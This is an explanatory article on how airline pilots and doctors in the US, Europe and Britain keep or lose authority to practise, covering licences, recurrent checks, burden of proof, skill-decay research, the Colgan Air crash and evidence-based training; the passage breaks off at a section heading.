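# Periodic recertification and revocation of authority in medicine and aviation

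## How do pilots and doctors keep or lose the right to practise?

Airline pilots and doctors need permission to work, which they get only after years of training and a series of examinations. Recertification is any recurring step they must complete to keep that permission, such as a simulator test, a medical examination or a review of recent work. Sometimes it involves little more than a form and a fee. Revocation is when the body that granted the permission takes it away. AI systems now raise a similar problem, because developers keep updating and retraining them after someone has approved them for use.

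Pilots and doctors must hold several permissions at once, issued by different bodies and expiring on different dates. Losing one can stop them from working even if the others are still valid.

### What an airline pilot holds

The basic credential for pilots in the United States is the pilot certificate, the American legal term for a pilot's licence, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues. *§ 61.19 Duration of pilot and instructor certificates and privileges*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations), says that a pilot certificate has no expiry date. It stays valid unless the pilot surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. The other things a pilot needs in order to use the certificate do have time limits.

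A pilot may also need a type rating, which is permission to fly a particular model of aircraft. The eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires one for the captain of any large or jet-powered aeroplane, and the airline rules in the eCFR also require one for first officers, the second pilots in the crew. To earn a rating for a multi-pilot aircraft in Europe, a pilot must complete an approved course and pass a written exam of at least 100 multiple-choice questions and a flying test, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*. An American type rating has no end date of its own, but a European one lasts 12 months. A British one also lasts 12 months, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *what to do if your rating is about to expire*.

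A medical certificate shows that a pilot is fit to fly, and how long it lasts depends on the pilot's age and job. The eCFR's *§ 61.23 Medical certificates* gives a US airline captain 12 months between examinations before the age of 40 and six months from then on. Most first officers need only a second-class certificate, which lasts 12 months, until they turn 60, when they must also meet the first-class standard. The same certificate can expire on different dates for different kinds of flying. For example, a 45-year-old who passes the first-class examination on 10 January 2026 may fly as an airline captain until 31 July 2026, do work that requires only a commercial pilot certificate until 31 January 2027, and fly privately until 31 January 2028.

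Airline pilots must also stay in practice. The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* bars a pilot from airline duty without three takeoffs and landings in that type of aeroplane in the past 90 days, though these can be done in a good enough simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more, supervised by a check pilot, an experienced pilot who examines colleagues. One of these takeoffs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before signing.

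The main recurring test is the proficiency check, in which a pilot performs prescribed procedures and manoeuvres, usually in a simulator, before an FAA inspector or a check pilot. Under the airline rules in the eCFR, a captain must have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months and either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six. First officers need a proficiency check or a course built around a simulated airline trip every 24 months, and a check or some simulator training every 12 months. As the rule is worded, a first officer can therefore stay current through training courses alone, provided they complete them satisfactorily.

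Airlines can instead use the Advanced Qualification Program, which the FAA approves airline by airline. Its cycle initially lasts up to 24 months, and the FAA can extend it to 36. Each cycle has at least two evaluation periods of equal length, and every pilot's proficiency is evaluated in each period. On the longest cycle, a period could therefore last 18 months.

Captains also have a line check, normally every 12 months in the US, in which a check pilot observes at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's routes. Airlines in the alternative programme can get approval to make these checks unannounced, as long as each captain has one at least every 24 months. Line checks serve a different purpose from the simulator session. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* relates line checks to normal operation and the other checks mainly to abnormal events and emergencies.

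European practice sets shorter intervals between checks. Under the CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, part of the British version of the European rules, an airline's own proficiency check is valid for six months and a line check for 12. Airlines can combine their proficiency check with the one that keeps the type rating valid, according to the CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230(a);(b);(f) Recurrent training and checking*. Some have moved part of the session to evidence-based training, which grades broader competencies. A pilot's checks and type rating must all be current at the same time. Under the consolidated EU regulation on aircrew (EUR-Lex, 2026), pilots can use a licence only while their ratings and medical certificate are valid.

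### What a doctor holds

A US doctor's licence comes from a state medical board, and a doctor who works in several states normally needs permission from each. It is a broad permission. Nothing in an ordinary licence confines a psychiatrist to psychiatry or a surgeon to one kind of operation, whereas a pilot's authority narrows to the type of aeroplane and sometimes to the airport. (US captains need a recent visit, or approved study of pictures, before flying into certain difficult airports.)

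In American medicine, specialty boards and hospitals grant credentials that are narrower than a licence. A specialty board, such as the one for internal medicine, grants board certification to doctors who meet the standard of that specialty. Certification is separate from the licence and formally voluntary, although employers and insurers often ask for it, and keeping it involves a recurring programme called maintenance of certification. Hospital privileges are the most specific permission. A hospital grants them for individual procedures or defined groups of procedures, so a licensed and certified surgeon may still lack permission to perform a given operation there.

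British doctors deal mainly with one national regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the medical register and issues the licence to practise. Every five years it uses a doctor's annual appraisals to decide whether to confirm the licence, in a process called revalidation. The GMC also keeps a specialist register, which a doctor must join before taking a permanent consultant post in the National Health Service. What a doctor may do in a particular hospital depends on the employer or, in the private sector, on practising privileges.

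| Who | Permission | Who grants or checks it | How long it lasts | What keeps it in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline pilot | Pilot certificate and type rating | FAA | No expiry date | Nothing further for the document itself |
| | Medical certificate | Medical examiner acting for the FAA | Captains: 12 months under 40, 6 months from 40. Most first officers: 12 months, then 6 from age 60 | Medical examination |
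| | Recent experience | Airline | 90 days | Three takeoffs and landings |
| | Proficiency check (standard rules) | FAA inspector or check pilot | Captains: 12 months, with a check or simulator course every 6. First officers: 12- and 24-month requirements | A pass; first officers may substitute simulator training |
| | Line check (standard rules) | Check pilot | Captains: 12 months | A satisfactory flight on the airline's routes |
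| European airline pilot | Licence | National aviation authority | No expiry date | Nothing further for the document itself |
| | Type rating | National aviation authority | 12 months | Proficiency check |
| | Medical certificate | Aeromedical examiner or centre | 12 months; 6 from age 60 | Medical examination |
| | Recent experience | Airline | 90 days | Three takeoffs, approaches and landings |
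| | Airline's proficiency check | Airline's examiner | 6 months | A pass |
| | Line check | Airline's examiner | 12 months | A satisfactory flight on the airline's routes |
| US doctor | Licence | State medical board | Commonly 1 to 3 years | Application, fee, declarations and usually continuing education |
| | Board certification | Specialty board | Commonly 5 or 10 years | Maintenance of certification |
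| | Hospital privileges | Hospital | Usually 2 or 3 years | The hospital's review of the doctor's record |
| UK doctor | Licence to practise | GMC | 5-year cycle | Revalidation, plus an annual fee |
| | Specialist registration | GMC | No separate expiry date | Continued registration |
| | Permission to work in a hospital | Employer or private hospital | Length of the contract or agreement | The hospital's own terms |

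The big difference is that airline pilots must regularly show their skill to an examiner, while a US doctor's licence normally renews without any test of skill. Under the standard rules, an airline captain flies for an examiner at least once a year, and in Europe both pilots do so about twice a year. The contrast is a little weaker for American first officers, who can substitute training courses, and for captains on the longer alternative cycles. It also applies only to licences. Certification boards do test American doctors, mostly on knowledge, and hospitals look at the results of their work, but a doctor can lose certification and remain fully licensed.

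### Four ways to lose authority

Authority to practise can expire without anyone accusing the holder of anything, or even noticing. Under the definitions in European aviation law, available on EUR-Lex, a pilot who acts before a rating's end date "revalidates" it, while one who lets it lapse must "renew" it. In British medicine, "revalidation" instead means the GMC's five-yearly decision. Authority can expire because of incompetence, but also because the holder took parental leave or missed an appointment.

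Under the US airline rules in the eCFR, an examiner may give a pilot who fails part of a proficiency check extra training during the check, then have the pilot repeat the failed manoeuvres and any others that seem relevant. If the performance is still unsatisfactory, the airline cannot use the pilot until the pilot passes a proficiency check, but the pilot's FAA certificate remains valid. The closest equivalent in American medicine is failing a specialty board's assessment. A doctor who fails may lose board certification, but the failure does not in itself affect the doctor's licence.

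Suspension temporarily withdraws the right to practise. *About Physician Discipline*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards, the umbrella body for the US licensing boards, describes two forms of suspension. One lasts for a specified period, perhaps during an investigation, and the other lasts until the doctor meets some requirement. Boards can also act before an investigation is over if patients face immediate harm, for instance from a doctor impaired by alcohol. The FAA can similarly issue emergency orders.

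Revocation ends the authority to practise, with no automatic reinstatement. A doctor whose licence is revoked can no longer practise in that state, and a pilot whose certificate is revoked has to apply for a new one. The FAA can revoke a certificate after a re-examination, an inspection or another investigation, under the eCFR's *§ 13.19 Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*. Medical boards can also stop short of revocation by putting a doctor on probation or restricting a licence, for example by removing the right to prescribe. A doctor under investigation sometimes surrenders the licence before the board decides.

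### Who has to prove what

American pilots can challenge FAA decisions about their certificates before the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that also investigates crashes. Under the board's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*, published in the eCFR, a pilot has 60 days to petition if the FAA refuses to issue or renew a certificate, and the pilot carries the burden of proof. If the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, the pilot has 20 days to appeal, and the FAA carries the burden.

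An end date matters even when nobody doubts the holder, because the holder must qualify again. A pilot certificate never expires, so the FAA must make a case to take it away. The medical certificate does expire, and the same pilot must satisfy the FAA again every six or 12 months. A pilot who does not meet the medical standards can still ask for a special authorisation, but the eCFR's *§ 67.401 Special issuance of medical certificates* requires the pilot to show that flying would not endanger the public.

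With a failed check, as with expiry, the pilot has to demonstrate satisfactory performance, and the examiner does not have to prove that the pilot is dangerous.

Whether a pilot can fly during a dispute also depends on the type of case. An ordinary FAA order does not take effect while a timely appeal is pending, so the pilot can keep flying if everything else is in date. An emergency order takes effect immediately, even though the FAA still has to prove its case. A pilot whose medical certificate has lapsed cannot fly while contesting a refusal to renew it. The Safety Board's rules also let a pilot ask it to dismiss allegations about conduct more than six months before the FAA's notice. The FAA can respond by showing a good reason for the delay or a public interest in the penalty, and the rule does not apply if the allegations would show that the pilot lacks the qualifications to hold a certificate.

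Medicine divides the burden of proof in much the same way. A doctor renewing a licence must supply what the state requires, and the board can refuse to renew it. When a board wants to discipline a doctor, the doctor is presumed innocent through the formal hearing, according to FSMB. In Britain, the GMC must prove disputed facts to a tribunal on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely true than not.

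The burden of proof can also shift during a case. When a board suspends a doctor until the doctor completes treatment, the board has already made its case, and the doctor must then show that the condition is met. After revocation, the former holder becomes an applicant again. Pilots face a further obstacle if the FAA refuses their application within a year of the revocation. The Safety Board will dismiss a petition over that refusal if the FAA asks, unless the revocation order provides otherwise.

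All of these procedures can pass someone who is unfit or fail someone who is fit. A check's sensitivity is the share of unfit people, or faulty systems, that it catches. If 20 of a hypothetical airline's 1,000 pilots were unfit and a check failed 15 of them, its sensitivity would be 75 per cent. A false positive is a fit person, or a sound system, that a check fails. If the same check also failed 49 of the 980 fit pilots, it would produce more than three false positives for every unfit pilot it caught.

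When evidence is limited, the burden of proof determines which of these errors is more likely. Requiring doctors and pilots to prove their fitness will keep some fit people out of work because they cannot yet prove it. If the regulator has to prove unfitness, some unfit people will keep working and put patients or passengers at risk until the regulator can prove its case.

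## Do professional skills fade enough to justify an expiry date?

An expiry date makes sense only if someone who was competent a few years ago may not be competent now. This can happen in three ways. People lose skills they do not use. Standards change, so a treatment that a doctor learned at medical school can become the wrong one. People who do the job every day can develop bad habits. Researchers have good evidence on disuse, conflicting evidence on outdated knowledge and very little on habits.

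### Skills that people stop using

In 1998 the psychologists Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly combined the results of 53 articles on how skills decline without practice. Each article compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a break. The psychologists measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much performance usually varies between people. Someone who starts at the average and loses one standard deviation ends up at about the 16th percentile of the freshly trained group.

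In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) reports that people tested within a day had lost almost no skill, while those tested after more than a year had lost about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations. Tatel also repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only skills that involve physical movement. The table shows the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

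| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, physical skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | None (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
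| Over 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The losses reported in 1998 do not rise steadily with time. People tested after one to three months had lost less than people tested within a week, perhaps because the studies in each group used different tasks. Only three results covered a gap of more than a year. The figures are good evidence that long breaks damage skills, but they are too uneven to support a specific limit in months.

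Skill loss also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell much more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). People also lost more on continuous tasks, such as keeping aim on a moving target, than on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training relevant to workplaces. It found a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. Later analysis of the same material suggested that people lost less on continuous tasks than on fixed sequences, contrary to Arthur and colleagues' finding.

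*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, used 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

Those numbers describe people who learned a skill and then mostly stopped using it, so they don't directly support the six-monthly checks that European airline pilots take. In Tatel's version of the analysis, the length of the break explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy results. Performance declined less on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and even occasional practice slowed the decline. A pilot who lands an aeroplane every week will therefore probably lose less skill than a trainee who has not flown since the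 course ended.

People also tend to relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In an early experiment that Tatel describes, a researcher named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained over 11 days. If professionals relearn skills this quickly, a short refresher may be enough for someone returning from a break.

Disuse is a particular problem with emergency skills, because doctors may go years without needing them. Tatel cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first certified. But these were students, and a pass rate can fall sharply after a modest loss of skill if most people only just passed the first time. Boet and colleagues, however, reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2011 that complex procedural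 skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator.

### Pilots who fly often but rarely by hand

Airline pilots seldom stop flying for long, but the autopilot and navigation computer now do much of the work. A pilot can therefore fly all year and still be out of practice at parts of the job.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

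Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar split among working airline pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, through arrivals, approaches and aborted landings in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.)

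The pilots' handling was mostly sound. On arrival with both systems off, they went off course once in 48 attempts. They missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds, compared with 8 per cent under full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant. During aborted landings, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when steering by the flight director and on 2 of 32 without it. Lack of practice probably does not explain this, since far more of them practised with the flight director on than off.

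Navigation went much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that follows the route and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none practised. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment, so they struggled instead with keeping track of where they were and what came next. Many also had difficulty diagnosing failed instruments.

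Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots before the experiment, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. All the pilots remembered thorough training in this kind of navigation, so forgetting is the most likely explanation, but some may never have been very good at it.

If the explanation is right, the American 90-day rule on takeoffs and landings has a weakness. It makes pilots regularly practise handling the aeroplane, a skill they seem to retain fairly well anyway, but not working out their position without a map display.

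### Habits that slip in daily practice

Casner and colleagues also measured attention by asking the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, enough to account for roughly 30 per cent of the differences in their performance. Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots may have got out of the habit of following the flight's progress while the computer was navigating.

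This study is about the closest the research comes to showing that habits drift, but the evidence is weak. A single test of sixteen pilots cannot show whether inattention caused the errors, or whether the inattentive pilots had ever been more careful. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same people at work over several years.

A scheduled test is also a poor way to find bad habits. A pilot who no longer cross-checks the computer on ordinary flights will probably cross-check it when an examiner is in the next seat. The pilot still has the skill, so an expiry date would do little about the habit unless renewal depended on how the pilot behaves at work.

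### Knowledge that goes out of date

Doctors can fall behind even if they see patients every day. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care*, examined 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with age or years in practice. In 32, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen showed no association, two showed performance rising and then falling, and only two showed older or more experienced doctors doing better on some or all outcomes.

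Choudhry called the results paradoxical in the Harvard Gazette's *New systems needed to support new knowledge* (2005), because people generally assume that experience improves care. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the studies measured four areas: knowledge, following recommended standards for diagnosis and prevention, following recommended standards for treatment, and patients' health. The first three largely test whether a doctor is up to date. Someone who trained 30 years ago is most likely to do badly in those areas, which makes the results less surprising.

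Choudhry and colleagues counted results instead of combining them because the studies used so many different measures. Their review therefore shows how often older doctors did worse, but not by how much. Comparing older doctors with younger ones also cannot show that anyone got worse, because some older doctors may be practising exactly as they always have while the standard has changed.

Later studies give a more favourable picture of experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021) reviewed 52 studies that were published after Choudhry's search ended and contained 63 evaluations. More experience was associated with better care, at least on some measures, in 27 evaluations and with worse care in 14, while 22 found no association. Of the 11 studies that covered safety, six favoured experienced doctors and none favoured inexperienced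 ones. Four of those six covered only surgical patients.

In one of the largest safety studies, complication rates after childbirth fell by 0.21 per cent a year during a doctor's first decade in practice, 0.11 per cent a year during the second and 0.05 per cent a year during the third. These doctors kept improving for three decades, which is longer than any recertification cycle.

The two reviews conflict partly because they define experience differently. Choudhry and colleagues used age and years since graduation, while Ajmi and Aase also counted caseload, the number of patients a doctor treats or procedures a doctor performs. They describe a study of 356 heart specialists and about 145,000 cases, in which patient death rates were lower for doctors with higher caseloads but did not vary with years since medical school. Similarly, in a review of 57 studies of surgeons, 44 linked better results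 to higher case volume and 11 linked them to more years of experience, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows*. Hospitals may therefore learn more from how many operations a surgeon has done recently than from the date on the surgeon's certificate.

Newer research still shows signs of outdated practice. Ajmi and Aase cite a study of 104,618 patients in which doctors less than nine years out of training found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, at a 6 per cent higher rate than doctors with 27 to 51 years in practice. In another study, of more than three million patients, older generalists provided more services of little medical benefit. But Ajmi and Aase did not formally grade the studies' quality, and 50 of the 52 were observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the results.

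A newer review by Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, looked at age instead of years in practice and again found mixed results. Older surgeons generally had fewer patient deaths, but there was some evidence that older doctors in non-surgical care had more. All 17 studies were observational, and Heybati and colleagues judged seven of them to have a severe or critical risk of bias. Their review mainly strengthens the case for treating surgery separately and weakens any claim that doctors in general get worse with time.

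Even when knowledge does go out of date, giving each doctor a fixed recertification deadline is an awkward remedy. When a guideline changes, a doctor who certified the month before may need the new information as much as one who certified nine years earlier. Boards could address this more directly by requiring every affected doctor to learn the new standard soon after it appears.

### How long would a problem go unnoticed?

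Suppose a pilot or doctor develops a lasting problem that only a scheduled check can reveal. Checks take place every T months, and each one detects the problem with probability s, its sensitivity.

If the problem starts at a random moment between two checks, the average wait for the next one is half the interval, or T/2. That check may miss it. The average number of misses before a check catches the problem is 1/s - 1, and each miss adds another T months. The average delay is therefore:

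T/2 + T(1/s - 1) = T(1/s - 1/2)

Suppose, for illustration, that each check detects 80 per cent of the problems present. A problem would then last, on average, three-quarters of the interval between checks before being detected. That is 4.5 months with six-monthly checks and 3.75 years with five-yearly ones.

| Sensitivity of each check | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
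| 100% | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 4.5 months | 9 months | 3.75 years |
| 50% | 9 months | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| 20% | 27 months | 4.5 years | 22.5 years |

Frequent checks can find problems sooner than rare ones, even if they are much less reliable. A six-monthly check that has only a one-in-five chance of catching a problem each time still finds it sooner, on average, than a perfect check every five years.

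Frequent checks also fail more people who are fit. In the hypothetical airline described earlier, the check wrongly failed 5 per cent of fit pilots. If each result were independent, about 40 per cent of fit pilots would fail at least one of ten six-monthly checks over five years, compared with 5 per cent if they were checked only once in that time.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that a problem missed once has the same chance of being caught next time. Real checks often repeat the same exercises, so a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate without a computer could pass every one if none of them tests that skill. If a check always catches 80 per cent of problems and never catches the other 20 per cent, its sensitivity is 80 per cent, but one problem in five goes undetected however often the airline repeats it. If each check instead had an independent 80 per cent chance of catching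 each problem, five checks would miss only about one in 3,000. Where checks keep missing the same problems, changing the exercises or the examiner could help more than checking more often.

The timing assumption can also fail, because people often practise before a test and let their skills slide afterwards. If problems always begin just after a check, the average delay becomes T/s, or 7.5 months instead of 4.5 for the six-monthly example. When skills fade slowly, early checks are less likely to detect the small decline. However, a colleague or a patient may report a problem long before the next check. When someone stops practising altogether, an employer can require a test before that person returns, without waiting for the scheduled date.

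To choose an interval, a regulator also needs to know how often problems arise. Suppose 10 pilots in an airline of 1,000 develop a problem each year, each check catches 80 per cent of the problems present, and the airline replaces pilots whose problems are caught. About four pilots would be flying with an undetected problem at any time under six-monthly checks, and about 38 under five-yearly ones. If only one pilot a year developed a problem, both numbers would be ten times smaller and the case for frequent checks much weaker. Research on skill decay does not provide this rate for working professionals, because it mostly measures people who have stopped practising. The reviews of doctors do not provide it either, because they compare groups without counting how many individuals fall below a safe standard each year.

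## What does a simulator check show, and why did airlines change it?

Pilots know beforehand much of what the examiner will ask them to do in a traditional proficiency check, so the check can miss the same problems each time, and repeating it then does little good. Some airlines have replaced part or all of the check with exercises that are harder to predict.

### A traditional check

European airline pilots must pass a proficiency check in the three months before their type rating expires, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2193* (2020). The check usually takes place in a simulator and follows a list of manoeuvres in the EU's aircrew rules. Some are compulsory in every check. For instance, the pilot must abandon one takeoff and continue another after an engine fails. With one engine out, the pilot must also fly an approach by hand, break off an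 approach, and make a landing. The examiner then adds other faults, such as a fire or a hydraulic failure.

When every engine is working, the rules generally require the pilot to stay within 100 feet of the assigned height, 5 degrees of the heading and 5 knots of the speed. After an engine failure, the pilot may stray 10 degrees from the heading and fly up to 10 knots too fast, but still only 5 knots too slow. A pilot who fails more than five items must retake the whole check. One who fails five or fewer repeats only those items, but must retake the whole check after failing any of them again.

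A pass is good evidence that a pilot can perform these manoeuvres when expecting them. This matters because a pilot who loses an engine on takeoff has only seconds to respond. A pass is weaker evidence of how the pilot would handle an emergency that is hard to recognise.

### Emergencies that pilots do not expect

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies they had practised in training. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies occurred in the usual way, according to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven said this was because ordinary drills give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in its different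 forms.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the earlier experiment had not reported any check that the pilots were surprised. They had 20 airline pilots recover twice from the same stall, in which the wings lose lift and the pilot must lower the nose. The pilots did this once when they knew the stall was coming and once when they thought they had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. For the surprise stall, a researcher asked them to rate their motion sickness just as it began.

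Sixteen pilots started the recovery correctly, by lowering the nose, when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. Responses to the surprise stall also took about four seconds instead of two, though part of that delay probably came from looking away from the instruments to answer the question. All the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height.

Landman and five colleagues (2018) then tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most did not know well. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other half practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind and in when and how each failure happened. In a final test that combined the two failures, nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the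 runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control.

That is a large difference for about half an hour of practice, but the test came soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted until the next check. The varied group also did no better on an unrelated problem, a faulty airspeed reading. Varied practice helped pilots apply a familiar principle in a new situation but may not have made them better at handling surprises in general.

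Surprise may be only part of the difficulty. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) asked 26 pilots to sort spoken numbers into odd and even while flying eight scenarios. Pilots responded more slowly when they felt more startled, meaning shocked by something sudden or threatening. Response speed had no significant link with surprise, the feeling that events do not match expectations. An examiner can easily change the order of the faults in a simulator, but it is harder to make pilots feel that they are in danger.

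### A captain with several failed checks

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop flying from Newark to Buffalo crashed, killing 50 people. A device called the stick shaker vibrated the controls to warn of an approaching stall, but the captain responded wrongly, and the aeroplane stalled and did not recover, as the trade publication AIN reported in *NTSB* (2010).

The captain had struggled with flight tests before. Mark Rosenker of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed three early failures in *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*. The NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), covers the captain's later difficulties in section 1.5.1.2, *Federal Aviation Administration Certificate Disapprovals and Colgan*.

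| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | Instrument rating | Failed, then passed after more training |
| May 2002 | Commercial pilot certificate | Failed, then passed after more training |
| April 2004 | Multi-engine certificate | Failed, then passed after more training |
| October 2005 | First proficiency check at Colgan | Passed after repeating one item |
| October 2006 | Recurrent proficiency check | Failed on abandoned takeoffs, judgement and landings from a circling approach, among other items |
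| 2007 | Airline transport pilot certificate | Failed on landing after an engine failure, passed in October |

AIN (2010) noted that he was technically cleared to fly because he had passed the later checks. When Colgan hired him, it did not ask him for the waiver it needed to see his failed tests in the FAA's files. Colgan's own training records were not detailed enough to analyse his pattern of poor performance, according to the NTSB findings in the FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022). Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance* reported that the NTSB thought Colgan should have identified him for remedial training, and that neither pilot had adequate training for an unexpected stall.

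The captain's earlier failures do not prove that he was bound to mishandle a stall. Investigators examined his record because he had crashed, and other pilots with similar records may fly safely throughout their careers.

Still, a pilot's full record can be much more informative than the latest result. Suppose that 2 per cent of pilots are weak, and that each check independently fails 40 per cent of weak pilots and 5 per cent of sound ones. If we know only that a pilot passed the latest check, the chance that the pilot is weak is about 1 per cent. If we also know that the pilot failed three of the last eight checks, the chance is about 51 per cent.

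After a campaign by the victims' families, Congress required an electronic [Pilot Records Database], which the FAA established in a 2021 rule.

The Federal Register's *Pilot Records Database* (2021) ended the older paper-based system on 9 September 2024. The Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 111.135*) now requires an airline to look up and evaluate a pilot's failed practical tests before the pilot starts work. Employers must also upload check pilots' comments so the next airline can see more than a pass or a fail, according to JD Supra.

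The database mainly helps airlines decide whom to hire. US rules now separately require airlines to look for repeated failures among their current pilots and provide remedial training. Congress also ordered airlines to teach stall recovery in simulators by March 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

### How evidence-based training works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, proposed a bigger change in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013). Regulators had largely based the old requirements on crashes of early jets. They kept adding exercises as new kinds of accident happened, until training became what ICAO called a "tick box" approach. Meanwhile, aircraft had become more reliable, and many accidents involved aeroplanes that were working properly.

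An international working group looked for evidence of what pilots needed to practise. It used observers' reports from about 10,000 ordinary flights, recorded data from more than 3 million flights, and over 3,000 accidents and incidents in the NTSB's files from 1962 to 2010. It also studied airlines' training results.

Experienced pilots then scored possible threats and errors from 1 to 5 for likelihood, severity and how much training would help. The group multiplied the three scores and kept items above the median if training offered at least a moderate benefit. For example, a hypothetical threat scoring 2 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 4 for training benefit would have a product of 40. The group also kept items whose likelihood multiplied by severity was above the median, and any others for which training offered a significant benefit.

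This evidence helps airlines decide what to practise, but it does not test ICAO's more ambitious claim that mastering a limited set of competencies prepares pilots for unforeseen situations. The varied-practice experiment supports that claim only partially, because the benefit did not extend to the unrelated airspeed fault.

A competency is a combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that a pilot needs for the job. The European version has nine:

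- applying knowledge
- applying procedures
- communication
- controlling the flight path by hand
- controlling it with automation
- leadership and teamwork
- problem-solving and decision-making
- situation awareness
- workload management

Instructors judge each one from observable behaviours, such as whether a pilot shares out tasks when the crew gets busy.

ICAO's model programme gives each pilot 48 simulator hours over three years, divided into modules. A module normally begins with an evaluation, in which the crew flies a realistic trip and something goes wrong. The instructor plays air traffic control and the cabin crew, but normally does not interrupt or teach. Next, the pilots practise demanding manoeuvres to maintain their handling skills. In the last and longest phase, they work through more scenarios, and the instructor can stop to help. The instructor adapts these scenarios to the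 weaknesses seen in the evaluation.

In an invented example, a captain being evaluated deals with a hydraulic failure while also handling the radio and reprogramming the route. The captain gives the first officer nothing to do and begins the approach before the crew has finished the checklist. Near the ground, the first officer notices that the flaps are in the wrong position. The captain has flown accurately and can later explain the procedure perfectly.

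The instructor therefore traces the error to workload management and grades that skill 1 on Europe's five-point scale, which is below the required standard. The instructor then sets up a fuel leak on a different route, because repeating the hydraulic failure would mostly teach the captain to remember the flaps. When the captain again tries to do everything, the instructor stops the exercise. They discuss how to share the work and try another scenario. If the captain manages the workload safely this time, the captain can return to flying. If not, ICAO advises taking the captain off airline flights until further training and assessment show the required competence.

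### Keeping or replacing the old check

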